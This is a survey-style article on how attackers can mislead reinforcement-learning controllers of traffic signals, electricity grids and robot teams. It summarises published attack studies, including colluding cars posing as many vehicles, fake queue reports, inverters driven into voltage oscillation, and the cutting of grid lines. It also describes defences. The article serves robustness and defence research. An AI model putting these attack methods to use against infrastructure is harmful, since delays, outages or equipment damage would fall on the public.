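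$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma m\epsilon L}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

If $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.06$, one agent is compromised, and $L$, $c$ and $p$ are all 1, then the one-step limit is 12 and the factor is 1,288, so the limit on the rise in cost is 15,456. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of an episode can never exceed 100, so an operator could not use such a limit to certify a team as safe.

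### What the MinMax attacker has to know

The attack is white-box. The attacker needs the agents' policies, a critic, the state of the whole system and a way to intercept several agents' sensor readings. The critic may be the hardest to get, because agents need it only for training and it may never leave the developer's computers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train substitute networks on observed behaviour or estimate the necessary information through repeated queries, but did not test either.

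Speed is another obstacle. The attack took about 0.6 seconds per step in the hand simulation, so on similar hardware it could not keep up with a controller that acts several times a second. An attacker might avoid the delay by training a network in advance to produce the sensor errors directly. The delay doesn't matter to a developer who tests a team in simulation, and the developer already has the policies and the critic.

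## How exposed are traffic signals and road vehicles?

The MinMax attacker needed access to the team's policies, critic and sensors. An attacker may need much less to manipulate a traffic signal, because some designs count cars using radio reports that the cars send. In simulations, false reports have delayed other drivers at a single junction and across a small city. But few real signals use reinforcement learning so far, and at least one live system does not rely on vehicle reports.

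### What runs on real streets

*Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most specific recent claim of live use. Traffic-R1 is a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to choose signal phases, the sets of movements that get a green light at the same time. According to the abstract, the model manages signals that affect more than 55,000 drivers a day. Zou and colleagues repeated the claim in the version they presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. The system covers ten junctions in the business district of a large Chinese city that the paper does not name.

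The paper's appendix describes a more limited role for Traffic-R1. Regulations and safety rules do not allow it continuous direct control of the signals. For routine traffic, a separate program forecasts the next day's flow from 30 days of records. Traffic-R1 turns the forecast into a timing plan, which experts at the traffic authority approve before it takes effect. The model responds to live conditions only during incidents, under supervision. It gets its information from roadside cameras and radar.

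In a six-week trial, the operators alternated each week between Traffic-R1 and manual control. During the weekday evening peak, the average queue was 31.3 with the model and 34.5 without it, a reduction of 9.3%. The abstract gives the reduction as "more than 5%". The trial does not show how the model compares with actuated control, the standard automatic method, which extends or ends a green light based on detector readings.

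Some other papers sound closer to live use than they are. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) tested its controllers in a simulation based on traffic data from Coral Gables, Florida. In the simulation, delay was 4.9% to 19.9% lower than under actuated control. *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated five junctions on one road in Taoyuan, Taiwan, and does not claim any live use. In the busy hour used for training, its best version cut the average journey to 231 seconds, from 384 under a fixed timing plan. But versions trained only on constant proportions of turning traffic did worse than the fixed plan in a quieter hour.

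Software agents have also controlled real traffic signals without any clear link to reinforcement learning. *Deployment of a Plug-In Multi-Agent System for Traffic Signal Timing*, by Torabi, Zalila-Wenkstern and colleagues, describes agents that exchanged feedback and adjusted timings together at three junctions in Richardson, Texas. Agents can cooperate this way without learning from rewards, so the deployment is not evidence that MARL is in use.

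Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025) wrote that reinforcement learning remained untested for complex, coordinated signals under realistic field conditions. In March 2026, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, listed four obstacles to field use:

- Researchers rarely test trained controllers on traffic that differs much from the training traffic.
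- Training in detailed simulators is slow.
- Many studies simplify the phases and timing rules of real signals.
- Many compare their results with fixed timing plans, which are easier to beat than actuated control.

Traffic-R1's trial addresses some of these concerns, but it covered only ten junctions, and people approved the routine plans. In a simulation of one hypothetical junction, Kwesiga and colleagues' own controller reduced average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the traffic movement, compared with well-tuned actuated control. None of the four obstacles concerns attackers, so a controller could overcome all of them and still be easy to mislead with false data.

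Zou, Huang, Kwesiga and their respective colleagues train their controllers before use, and none describes a controller that keeps learning after deployment. The immediate threat to these controllers is therefore false observations, though false rewards would matter if operators later introduced online learning.

Research on fleets of vehicles that learn together is also at an early stage. *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports what it calls the first attempt to apply decentralised MARL to mixed traffic on a large network. Earlier work mostly covered small networks or single junctions. This research does not show how carmakers train the driving software in vehicles already on the road.

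### Road users supply the data

A signal controller needs data on how many vehicles are waiting and for how long. The data can come from detectors in the road, cameras, radar, or messages that vehicles send to roadside equipment. Using messages can save the city the cost of sensors, but the controller then depends on information from road users, who could falsify it to get a green light.

A digital signature can confirm that a message came from a device with valid credentials, but not that the message is true. The device's owner can still lie, a thief can steal the credentials, and a driver with several sets of credentials can pose as several vehicles.

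The same data may determine the reward. In Kwesiga and colleagues' controller, the observation includes the number of vehicles in each lane, which they assume will come from connected vehicles or video. The reward is

$$r = -\sum_{v}\frac{d_v}{d_{\max}}$$

where $d_v$ is the delay of vehicle $v$ and $d_{\max}$ is 300 seconds. Twenty cars with a delay of 30 seconds each produce a reward of −2. If an attacker adds five nonexistent cars with a delay of 60 seconds each, the reward falls to −3.

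A simulator supplies the true delays, but on a real road the operator would have to measure them, possibly from the same vehicle reports. If so, one false report could change both what an online learner observes and the reward it receives, so a driver could poison the reward without access to the controller. The attack studies below do not test this because they attack signals that have finished learning.

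Traffic signal controllers that do not use reinforcement learning can also be vulnerable to falsified vehicle data. Researchers have used such data against I-SIG, a connected-vehicle controller of this kind. A city that replaced a learned controller with a conventional one would still have to deal with false reports if it kept using vehicle reports.

### Cars that pose as ten

In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) studied a group of drivers who attack signals to shorten their own journeys. The simulation had 493 vehicles on a Monaco road network with 30 signals. The signals had learned their policies with a MARL method that lets neighbouring signals communicate.

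Thirty randomly chosen vehicles colluded. Each could report itself as any number of vehicles from 0 to 10. The colluders did not know the signals' policies. They used reinforcement learning to learn what to report, with a reward that rose as the group's waiting time fell. Each colluder saw the time, its next junction, the traffic there and how many other colluders were approaching. Colluders near the same junction could also exchange messages, because two of them might need a green light in different directions.

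The table gives average times in seconds over five runs, each with a different group of colluders.

| What colluders report | Colluders' waiting time | Colluders' journey | Others' waiting time | Others' journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The truth** | 15.3 | 83.3 | 25.3 | 121.8 |
| **A random number from 0 to 10** | 3.1 | 71.0 | 34.7 | 131.0 |
| **Always 10** | 2.0 | 69.8 | 37.6 | 134.6 |
| **What they have learned to report** | 1.2 | 69.1 | 40.9 | 138.1 |

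When the colluders used learned reports, their waiting time fell by 92.5% and everyone else's rose by 62%. Each colluder saved about 14 seconds per journey, or 7 minutes for the whole group, while the other 463 vehicles lost about 16 seconds each, or 125 minutes in total. The others lost about 18 seconds for every second the colluders saved, but this ratio is approximate because the others' waiting time varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 12.6 seconds).

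Learning contributed little to the colluders' gain, since always claiming to be ten vehicles already saved them 13.4 of the 14.2 seconds. This weakens Qu and colleagues' suggestion that operators update the signals' policies often so that colluders lack time to learn them. They estimate that 1,000 episodes of practice could take at least a year in real life, but colluders who always exaggerate need no practice.

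The average time saved per colluder also shrinks as the group grows, because more colluders then compete for the same green light. This gives a group some reason to stay small. But larger groups still saved more time in total, so the effect does not protect other drivers.

### One dishonest approach

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, ask how little an attacker needs to know. They attack a frozen controller at one simulated junction, modelled on a real one in Cologne with real traffic demand. Every ten seconds, the controller receives the queue length and the first car's waiting time for each of eight lanes, then chooses one of eight signal phases.

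The attacker sees these figures only for the two lanes of one approach, and sees which phase the signal chooses. It cannot read the controller's network. It can add fake cars to the queues on its own approach, up to a fixed number per lane, but it cannot hide real cars or change reports from elsewhere.

The attacker uses these observations to train a substitute network that predicts the signal's choices, and uses the network to decide what to report. The substitute predicts 79% of choices correctly, compared with 99% for a substitute that has the reports from all four approaches. The table shows the average waiting time in seconds across the junction.

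| Attacker | Up to 10 false cars per lane | Up to 20 false cars per lane |
|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| **Random exaggeration** | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| **Substitute network, one approach visible** | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| **Substitute network, all approaches visible** | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| **Always the largest permitted exaggeration** | 17.5 | 28.4 |

An attacker with no model of the controller did at least as much damage as one with a substitute network. In a separate comparison with ten false cars per lane, full access to the controller's network raised the average wait only from 16.4 to 17.0 seconds. The limits on what the attacker could report mattered far more. When Saleh and colleagues removed those limits, so that a white-box attacker could alter every input in either direction, the average wait reached 56.4 seconds. Keeping the controller's design secret would offer little protection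 against false reports.

Almost all of the extra delay affected other drivers. With ten false cars per lane, the average wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's approach and rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other three. The attacker's approach had a green light 66% of the time instead of 46%. The signal also changed phase less often, so the extra delay did not come from time lost to yellow lights.

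Even when the attack added 20 false cars per lane, the learned controller did better than a fixed timing plan, which produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds at the same junction. Saleh and colleagues did not compare it with actuated control, which would be a harder test.

The damage also depended on traffic. With 20 false cars per lane, the wait rose to about seven times its normal level when demand was 20% lower, and to about three times when demand was 20% higher. Saleh and colleagues also report that ten false cars per lane raised the wait for five separately trained controllers, from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds on average. The controller in the main experiments was therefore more vulnerable than most. (The paper's section on limitations, however, still describes all results as coming from a single controller.)

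The attacker knows little but has considerable access. Ten false cars per lane can mean 20 across the approach. To report that many, the attacker must either control a device that sends totals for the whole approach or pose as many vehicles at once. Saleh and colleagues do not claim that one properly authenticated car could do this. They suggest checking whether queues grow faster than is physically possible, but they did not test any defence. The experiment had only one junction and one agent, so it does not show how other signals would respond.

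### False traffic jams

An attacker can also leave the signals alone and mislead drivers about which roads are clear. Navigation apps estimate travel times partly using data from their users' phones. In one demonstration, a person slowly pulled a cart of phones running Google Maps along a street. The app displayed heavy congestion there and sent drivers elsewhere.

Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, simulate such attacks on whole networks. Travel time $W_e$ on a road $e$ depends on the number of vehicles $n_e$:

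$$W_e = f_e\left(1 + b_e\left(\frac{n_e}{c_e}\right)^{p_e}\right)$$

Here $f_e$ is the travel time on an empty road and $c_e$ is the road's capacity, while $b_e$ and $p_e$ determine how quickly congestion builds up. Suppose two parallel roads each take 10 minutes when empty and have a capacity of 1,000 vehicles, with $b_e = 0.15$ and $p_e = 4$. With 1,000 vehicles on each, every journey takes 11.5 minutes. If a false report of congestion moves 500 vehicles from one road to the other, the journey takes 10.1 minutes on the quieter road and 17.6 on the busier one. The false report alone raises total travel time by 37%.

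In the simulation, vehicles choose their next road at each junction and usually pick the route that looks fastest. The attacker adds false delays to the reported travel times. It knows the whole network and the position and destination of every vehicle, which is far more than Saleh and colleagues' attacker knows. A detector receives only the reported times and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack, but the defender receives a fixed penalty for each false alarm.

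The attacker and the detector use reinforcement learning, but the navigation system does not. Eghtesad and colleagues train each side in turn against a mixture of its opponent's earlier policies, aiming for a Nash equilibrium. The detector thus learns to account for an attacker that tries to avoid detection.

The tests used two artificial networks, with 6 and 20 junctions, and a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 road segments. In Sioux Falls, the learned attack was 22% more effective than the best of the simpler attacks, and the learned detector did 14% better than the best alternative defence. Considerable damage seems to remain even with the detector. The paper's conclusion gives the remaining deviation in travel time as 34%, but its results section could also mean that the detector reduces the deviation by about that much.

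### From one junction to the next

A false report at West can affect East in two ways, the first of which is through the movement of cars. If West gives one approach too much green time, it releases more cars than usual towards the next junction, and queues grow backwards on the approaches that get too little. A queued car takes up about 7.5 metres, so a 300-metre lane holds about 40 cars. If four more cars arrive each minute than leave, the lane fills in ten minutes. Cars at the junction behind it then can't enter the lane, even when their light is green.

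False data can also spread directly. In Huang and colleagues' system, each signal receives its own vehicle counts and those of its immediate neighbours. A false count at the middle junction of the five would therefore reach three signals, and East might prepare a green light for cars that do not exist. In simulation, the Traffic-R1 agents also send written messages to neighbours up to 2 kilometres away. Zou and colleagues found that these messages mattered little in ordinary traffic but were important in incidents involving several junctions, so a false message would probably do most harm during such an incident.

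The neighbours could also reduce the damage. If East has accurate detectors, it can respond to an unexpected stream of cars from West with more green time, which would keep the queue from backing up to West. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and leave the question to future work.

The other two studies do not show how delay spreads between signals. Qu and colleagues' averages cover the whole Monaco network, so they include any delay that spread from one signal to another. But the 30 colluders sent false reports wherever they drove, and the averages do not separate delay at the signals they misled from delay that spread to others. Eghtesad and colleagues measure total travel time across a network in which drivers change routes, but do not track how congestion moves between signals. To measure the spread, researchers would have to falsify reports at only one junction and record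 delays at each of the others, with and without shared observations.

### What the safeguards prevent

Signal controllers follow timing rules that limit what a policy can do. Kwesiga and colleagues build the usual rules into their system, and the policy can choose only among eight pairs of compatible phases. Before each decision, the software also removes any choice that would cut short a minimum green time or skip the yellow and all-red periods that clear the junction. If the minimum green is seven seconds and a light has been green for three, a false report cannot end the green for another four seconds.

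Signal cabinets commonly also contain a conflict monitor, a device that checks the lamps' electrical signals and switches the junction to flashing lights if conflicting greens appear together. Because it works independently of the controller, it can stop a dangerous command even if an attacker changes the command after the policy has chosen it. The signal studies here did not include a conflict monitor. Their attackers changed only reports, and the controllers could respond only with permitted phases.

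These rules do not ensure that each approach gets a fair share of green time. The controller that Saleh and colleagues attacked could choose only conflict-free phases and always showed three seconds of yellow before a change, but 20 false cars per lane raised the average wait fivefold.

Limits on how fast signal timings can change might help more with delay. In Huang and colleagues' system, the phases follow a fixed order, each green has a minimum and maximum length, and the policy can change a green by at most eight seconds from one cycle to the next. False reports would therefore take several cycles to shift the timings far, and every approach would still get some green in each cycle. Huang and colleagues chose these limits for stability and did not test them against an attack. Tight limits also slow the response to a real surge in traffic.

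Traffic-R1's live system uses cameras and radar and makes its routine plans in advance, so drivers cannot change those plans with a few false radio messages. An attacker would have to corrupt enough of the 30 days of records to change the forecast, and experts would then have to approve the resulting plan. The model is less protected during incidents because it reacts to current reports, but staff still supervise it.

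### Delay, ambulances and collisions

The attacks on signals and routes made waits and journeys longer. Whether they would endanger anyone depends partly on who is delayed. Eghtesad and colleagues argue that the most serious effect would be to delay emergency services, but neither they nor the two studies of attacks on signals measured this.

Indirect evidence suggests that signal control affects ambulance journey times. Zou and colleagues ran a simulation in which 5% of the traffic consisted of emergency vehicles. Their average journey took 216 seconds with Traffic-R1 and 288 seconds with MaxPressure, a conventional method that favours the traffic movements with the greatest queue pressure. The simulation involved no attack, so the 72-second difference came from signal control alone. Many real junctions can give ambulances priority, which could reduce the harm from false vehicle counts as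 long as the priority system still works.

False reports to a signal are less likely to cause collisions. As long as the timing rules and the conflict monitor work, the attacker can change who waits but cannot give crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time. Long waits might lead some drivers to run a red light, and a queue that extends into a junction creates other hazards, but the studies did not model either effect.

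Driving policies pose a more direct risk of collision than traffic signals do because they control steering and braking. Engineers can check all eight of a signal's phase choices in advance, but they cannot check every combination of speed, position and steering. The MinMax attack brought simulated vehicles closer to collision at a junction without traffic lights, although the attacker had full knowledge of the policies. A driver who only sends false reports to a signal has no comparable control over how other vehicles move.

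## How exposed are electricity grids?

Devices on an electricity grid share the same wires, so a change at one alters the voltage at its neighbours almost at once, whereas a false report at one traffic signal affects the next only when cars arrive or the signals share data. In one simulation, an attacker used this electrical link to make properly working controllers worsen a disturbance. In another, cutting a few lines caused a blackout on a grid run by a prize-winning controller. But most of the AI tools that grid operators describe advise staff and do not operate equipment.

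### Two jobs for a learning controller

Voltage control keeps the voltage close to its intended level, which engineers write as 1.0 per unit. With the common limit of 5% either way, 0.94 and 1.06 are both violations. Solar panels tend to raise the voltage on a local network at midday, and heavy demand lowers it in the evening. Part of the remedy is reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its devices. It does no useful work, but it raises or lowers the voltage. Inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, can supply or absorb reactive power up to a limit:

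$$Q_{\max} = \sqrt{S^2 - P^2}$$

Here $S$ is the inverter's rating and $P$ is the useful power it delivers. A 5 kVA inverter delivering 4 kW can supply or absorb up to 3 kvar.

Voltage control suits multiple agents because the devices involved are numerous, far apart and often have different owners. Each can measure the voltage at its own connection and respond without waiting for a central computer. Each agent also has fewer options to consider than a single controller would. The test grid in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) has 20 inverters with 21 settings each, so a single controller would choose among about $3 \times 10^{26}$ combinations, while an agent that controls one inverter chooses among 21 settings. The agents still need to coordinate, since ten inverters that all react to the same high voltage may push it too low.

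Line switching is used mainly on the high-voltage transmission grid, where power can take several routes. Operators can move power away from an overloaded line by changing which lines connect to each other at a substation. They monitor each line's load as a share of its thermal limit because a lasting overload may disconnect the line, as *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains.

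Suppose three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 240 MW between them, so each runs at 80% of its limit. If one fails, the other two carry 120 MW each, which is 20 MW over the limit. If one of these then disconnects, the last line has to carry all 240 MW. Operators try to avoid such cascades by running the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one component, a rule called N-1. Here the rule would limit the total to 200 MW.

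The French transmission operator RTE and its partners ran a series of competitions on line switching, called Learning to Run a Power Network. Many entrants used one agent for the whole grid, but several agents can divide the work. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) mentions a 2025 design in which a central coordinator directs agents that each make part of the decision.

### Advice in the control room

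TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has one of the first AI tools in a transmission control room. The tool, GridOptions, checks for overloads up to 24 hours ahead and proposes several ways to relieve them. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes its use by eight senior operators, who make every decision and carry it out themselves. The tool uses an optimisation method other than reinforcement learning, so it has no learning reward that an attacker could poison.

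Britain's system operator, NESO, found that similar tools were still in test environments or gave control rooms only limited support, and that they were not integrated with the systems operators use to monitor and control the grid. A German project, *InnOpTEM*, developed multi-agent reinforcement learning for line switching, alongside three other methods, but its results serve mainly as decision support for now.

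American operators describe a similar role for AI. Khan wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (October 2026) that PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, was not talking about autonomous operation. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as a source of recommendations for the staff who run most of the Texas grid.

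Switzerland's Swissgrid has gone further by letting its Optimizer automatically activate balancing energy, which keeps generation equal to consumption. Operators check the results. The Optimizer does not control voltage or line switching, and Steiner does not say in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* whether it uses reinforcement learning. It began as an advisory tool that staff hardly used, and Swissgrid brought the automatic version into service between January and May 2025. Other advisory tools could become automatic just as quickly.

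NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability* describes prototype AI controllers for local grids, which a German utility and its research partners tested in simulation in a project that ended in 2023. The word "agent" does not reliably indicate what such systems do. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten* notes that a German energy agency uses "multi-agent system" for software components that exchange information and follow fixed rules. It also describes a control-room "agent" from the Fraunhofer research institute that could only read data in its pilots.

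### Drawing other controllers into an oscillation

In *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs* (2022), Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues simulated an attacker who has taken over solar plants and uses other plants' voltage controllers to increase the damage. The idea comes from an earlier analysis by Ju and Lin, which showed that attackers could do nearly twice as much damage this way as with their own equipment alone.

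The benign controllers do not learn. Each follows a fixed rule:

$$q(t+1) = \left[q(t) - D\,(V(t)-1)\right]^{+}$$

Here $q$ is the reactive power the inverter supplies, $V$ is the voltage, $D$ sets the size of the response, and the bracket keeps the result within the inverter's limits. The controller supplies less reactive power or absorbs more when the voltage is above 1, and does the opposite when it is below 1.

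Suppose the attacker can shift the voltage by 0.03 in either direction, and the benign controllers together can do the same. The attacker raises the voltage to 1.03, and the controllers bring it back to 1.00. If the attacker then reverses, its equipment and the controllers all push the voltage down, and it falls to 0.94 before the controllers respond. Once they correct this, another reversal takes it to 1.06. Both values are outside the 5% limit, whereas the attacker alone could have moved the voltage only between 0.97 and 1.03.

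In the simulation, the attacker controlled three connection points and had readings only from them. Controllers at six other points followed the fixed rule. With realistic July weather and demand, the voltage rose above 1.25, and after two or three oscillations the calculation no longer produced a solution. Veith and colleagues then replaced the scripted attacker with a reinforcement learning agent rewarded for moving the voltage away from 1.0. The agent learned to cause the oscillation without any hint that this would work.

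The attacker is the only learner here, so the result is about feedback between controllers rather than corrupted learning. A frozen learned policy might have the same weakness, because it also responds to local readings in ways an attacker can discover. Veith and colleagues suggest that an adaptive controller could resist the attack, but they did not test one.

The simulation exaggerates the danger to a real grid. Each solar plant had a capacity of about 50 MVA, which the researchers chose to make the attack visible quickly. They also left out inertia, which slows changes on a real grid, and grid codes, the technical rules for connected equipment. They say a grid operator would disconnect the attacker after the first oscillation for breaking these codes, and they rate the threat to real power systems as low.

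### Cutting lines under a prize-winning agent

The clearest measurements for line switching come from *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), in which Pan, Lee and colleagues attacked agents that had won RTE's competitions. One of these, the KAIST agent, controls an entire grid by itself and can reconnect lines at substations and change the output of generators.

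Pan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that disconnects power lines, with a reward that rises as the agent's reward falls. Disconnecting a line changes the environment but leaves the agent's observations accurate. The attacker can disconnect at most one line every 50 steps, or about four hours, and can choose from only about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss would cause an immediate blackout.

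The experiments used two standard test grids, one with 14 buses (connection points) and part of another with 118. The score is 100 for perfect operation and 0 for an agent that does nothing on a grid without attacks. Each test lasts up to 72 hours, and the table gives the average time before a blackout or the end of the test.

| Attacker | 14-bus score | 14-bus hours | 118-bus score | 118-bus hours |
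|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 73.8 | 68 | 41.2 | 62 |
| **Cuts random lines** | 19.0 | 29 | −67.6 | 4.6 |
| **Has learned which lines to cut** | −15.4 | 13 | −80.8 | 2.9 |

On the larger grid, random line cuts did almost as much damage as learned ones, so the KAIST agent's main weakness was its inability to cope with losing lines. Learned cuts had a larger advantage over random ones against the PARL agent, which had won another competition. The PARL agent ran the grid for the full 72 hours without attacks, about 9 hours on average under random cuts, and 35 minutes under learned cuts.

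As with traffic signals, keeping the agent's design secret would not protect the grid enough. An attacker trained against a different agent, the competition's third-place entry, still caused a blackout after about 10 hours when the KAIST agent controlled the grid, compared with 66 hours without an attack.

These figures do not show how a conventional controller or human staff would have done after the same cuts, so some of the blackouts might have happened under any controller. But Pan and colleagues made the agent last longer on the 118-bus grid, the only one where they did this, by continuing its training while the learned attacker cut lines. The next table uses the worst of three tests for each trained agent, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

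| Attacker in the test | Normal training: score | Normal training: hours | Adversarial training: score | Adversarial training: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 41.2 | 62 | 56.3 | 72 |
| **Cuts random lines** | −72.1 | 5.4 | −24.1 | 26 |
| **Has learned which lines to cut** | −76.5 | 3.8 | −39.0 | 28 |

The retrained agent ran the grid about seven times as long as before under the learned attack, and it also did better without an attack. Training against random cuts did not have this effect, and the learned attacker caused a blackout after only 2 hours. Even the best agent failed after little more than a day. Pan and colleagues kept the attacker fixed during training and left repeated retraining of both sides to future work. Evidence from robots and Go suggests that an attacker trained against the retrained agent might find other weaknesses.

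### False voltage readings

Chung and Zhang test a different threat, in which the grid works normally but the controller receives false voltage readings. One central agent makes hourly decisions to control 20 solar inverters as well as batteries, capacitor banks and tap changers (transformers with adjustable voltage) on a standard 123-bus test grid.

The attacker has full access to the agent's network and can change each voltage reading by up to 0.1. The single-step attack calculates one change that should mislead the agent. The iterative attack makes 20 smaller changes of up to 0.0125 each, recalculating the best direction each time. The table gives the total voltage violations over 50 simulated days, where each bus outside the 5% limit counts as one violation per hour.

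| Training | Single-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| **Against single-step attacks** | 0 | 257 |
| **Against iterative attacks** | 0 | 0 |

The normally trained agent was a weak baseline, with 650 violations even without an attack. The agent trained against iterative attacks also earned a slightly higher reward than the normal agent when neither was attacked (−6.73 versus −7.11). Some of the improvement may therefore come from better training in general rather than from resistance to attack.

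As with the MinMax attack on robot hands, reward was a poor measure of safety. Against the normal agent, the iterative attack caused 81% more violations than the single-step attack but reduced the reward less, to −19.96 compared with −23.34 for the single-step attack.

An attack size of 0.1 is large for a grid. The paper gives no unit, but if the attack size is measured in per unit, as the voltages are, the attacker could report a normal voltage of 1.00 as 0.90 or 1.10. Both values are far outside the permitted range, and an operator who compared them with neighbouring readings might notice the attack. Chung and Zhang did not test whether the defence holds for other attack sizes.

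### When several agents control the voltage

Chung and Zhang's controller is a single agent, so their results do not show how one misled inverter affects others. In three of Li and colleagues' 18 simulated tasks, several agents control voltage, using data from real grids. Li and colleagues disturbed every agent's observations by up to 0.1 in some tests and one agent's by up to 0.2 in others. They also attacked actions by giving a hostile or random policy a weight of 10% in every agent's choices or 20% in one agent's.

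The experiments measured both performance during an attack and recovery afterwards. Each recovery test starts in the disturbed state left by an attack, and the agents then act without further interference. Recovery matters on a grid because a brief voltage dip may do little harm, but customers have a lasting problem if the agents cannot restore the voltage.

Of the three learning algorithms, MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, and MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with false observations. Better training settings improved performance under disturbance by 35% on average and recovery by 60%. But these findings combine all 18 tasks, 15 of which involve robot hands, drones or traffic, so they are only weak evidence about voltage control. Zhu and colleagues did not test MinMax on voltage control.

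Some defences consider several agents. Chung and Zhang describe a 2024 method by Yang, Liu and Wu for teams of solar inverters, which identifies the agents with the most influence on the voltage and trains the policies so that false observations change their actions less. They also describe a 2021 method in which a learned agent adjusts the settings of uncompromised devices to offset the effect of compromised ones. This adjustment is a practical version of the benign response that the MinMax attacker tries to anticipate.

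### What contains a bad action

A policy cannot make a device exceed its physical limits. An inverter with 3 kvar to spare, for example, cannot supply 10. But a device operating within its own limits can still push the voltage outside its permitted range. The tap changers in Chung and Zhang's grid can move the voltage by 10%, twice the permitted deviation, in 16 steps of 0.625%. An operator could restrict how far a learned policy may move the tap changers, but this would leave less room to respond to a real disturbance.

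A protection relay measures current or voltage and opens a circuit breaker when the reading passes a set limit. It does not depend on the learned controller, so it can act even if an attacker has completely misled the policy. However, a relay protects equipment by disconnecting it. In the example with three parallel lines, disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line but doubles the load on the last one. Relays can therefore prevent a fire or a burnt-out transformer and still leave customers without power. The N-1 rule reduces this risk by leaving spare capacity, though an attacker who can cut several lines may use it up.

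Human operators can reject bad advice, and a tool that looks a day ahead gives them time to examine it. The tools that NESO studied could not switch lines through the operators' control systems, so an attacker who took over such a tool would still have to persuade the staff. It is less clear how reliably staff would notice a bad recommendation. Viebahn and colleagues found that operators could use GridOptions easily, but the study did not test what happened when it gave poor advice. If an attacker falsified the grid data itself, the false data could mislead both the tool and the staff.

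An attacker who can open line breakers does not need to mislead a learned controller. Pan and colleagues' results are therefore most useful as a test of whether a controller can keep the grid running after an attack or a storm disconnects lines. False voltage readings are a more specific threat to learned controllers. They could damage appliances, wear out switching equipment or cause solar plants to disconnect, even if the grid as a whole kept running. Staff cannot approve every adjustment by thousands of inverters, and a voltage just outside its limits may persist for some time before a relay acts. If operators hand voltage control to learned policies, they will have to rely more on restricted settings and independent voltage measurements than on human review.

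## How exposed are robot teams, trading systems and language models?

A power grid operator can check a suspicious voltage reading against an independent meter. Such checks are harder for a robot that relies on its own view of its surroundings, and no instrument measures the right price of a share or the quality of a chatbot's answer. Learned policies have already flown fighter jets in tests, and training on human preferences is standard for chatbots. The attack experiments are much smaller in scale. The most relevant involve four simulated robots on a grid and a set of 50 preference labels.

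### Four robots on a grid

Multi-agent path finding means moving several robots from their starting points to their goals without collisions. A central computer that sees the whole floor can plan every route. In the decentralised version, each robot sees only its immediate surroundings and chooses its own next move. Developers commonly train one policy and give every robot a copy.

Suppose two robots enter a narrow corridor from opposite ends, and one has to back into a side bay to let the other pass. If a false reading makes the bay look occupied, that robot stays where it is and neither gets through.

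In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) tested how false readings affect a team of four simulated robots. The robots had 64 steps to reach their goals on an 8×8 grid, with obstacles in about a tenth of the cells. Each robot saw a 5×5 area as three layers of 25 values, which showed obstacles, other robots and a hint towards its goal. Every true value was 0 or 1. The score was the share of robots that reached their goals in time.

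The attacker has full access to the policy and alters the observations of all four robots at every time step. It can change each of the 75 values by up to $\epsilon$, within the range 0 to 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an empty cell can read 0.2 but not 1. Ahmed used two methods to find harmful changes, one in a single step and one in ten smaller steps, and also tested three kinds of random sensor fault. Varying the strength of each attack and fault gave 21 settings.

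| Training | No attack | Average over 21 settings | Worst setting | Ten-step attack, $\epsilon = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| **Adversarial** | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| **Adversarial plus smoothing** | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 75.8% |

The last column gives the lowest score from five random starting points for the attack.

The 2.5% is hard to interpret. Ahmed attributes it to the single-step attack with $\epsilon = 0.2$, but the ten-step attack of the same size left the normal policy with a score of 72.5%, even when the attacker used the best of five starting points. Ten steps should normally find a more harmful change than one, so the ten-step search may have worked badly, or the 2.5% may belong to a different setting. The last column is safer to rely on, and it still shows that the normal policy lost more than half of its success and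 that the combined training recovered 33 percentage points.

The adversarial training alters the observations in 30% of the policy's training samples. It penalises the policy if its action probabilities change much when an observation changes slightly, and it keeps the version that performs best under attack instead of the one with the highest normal reward. The smoothing stage then makes copies of each observation with random noise added and penalises the policy if it does not clearly favour the same action across them.

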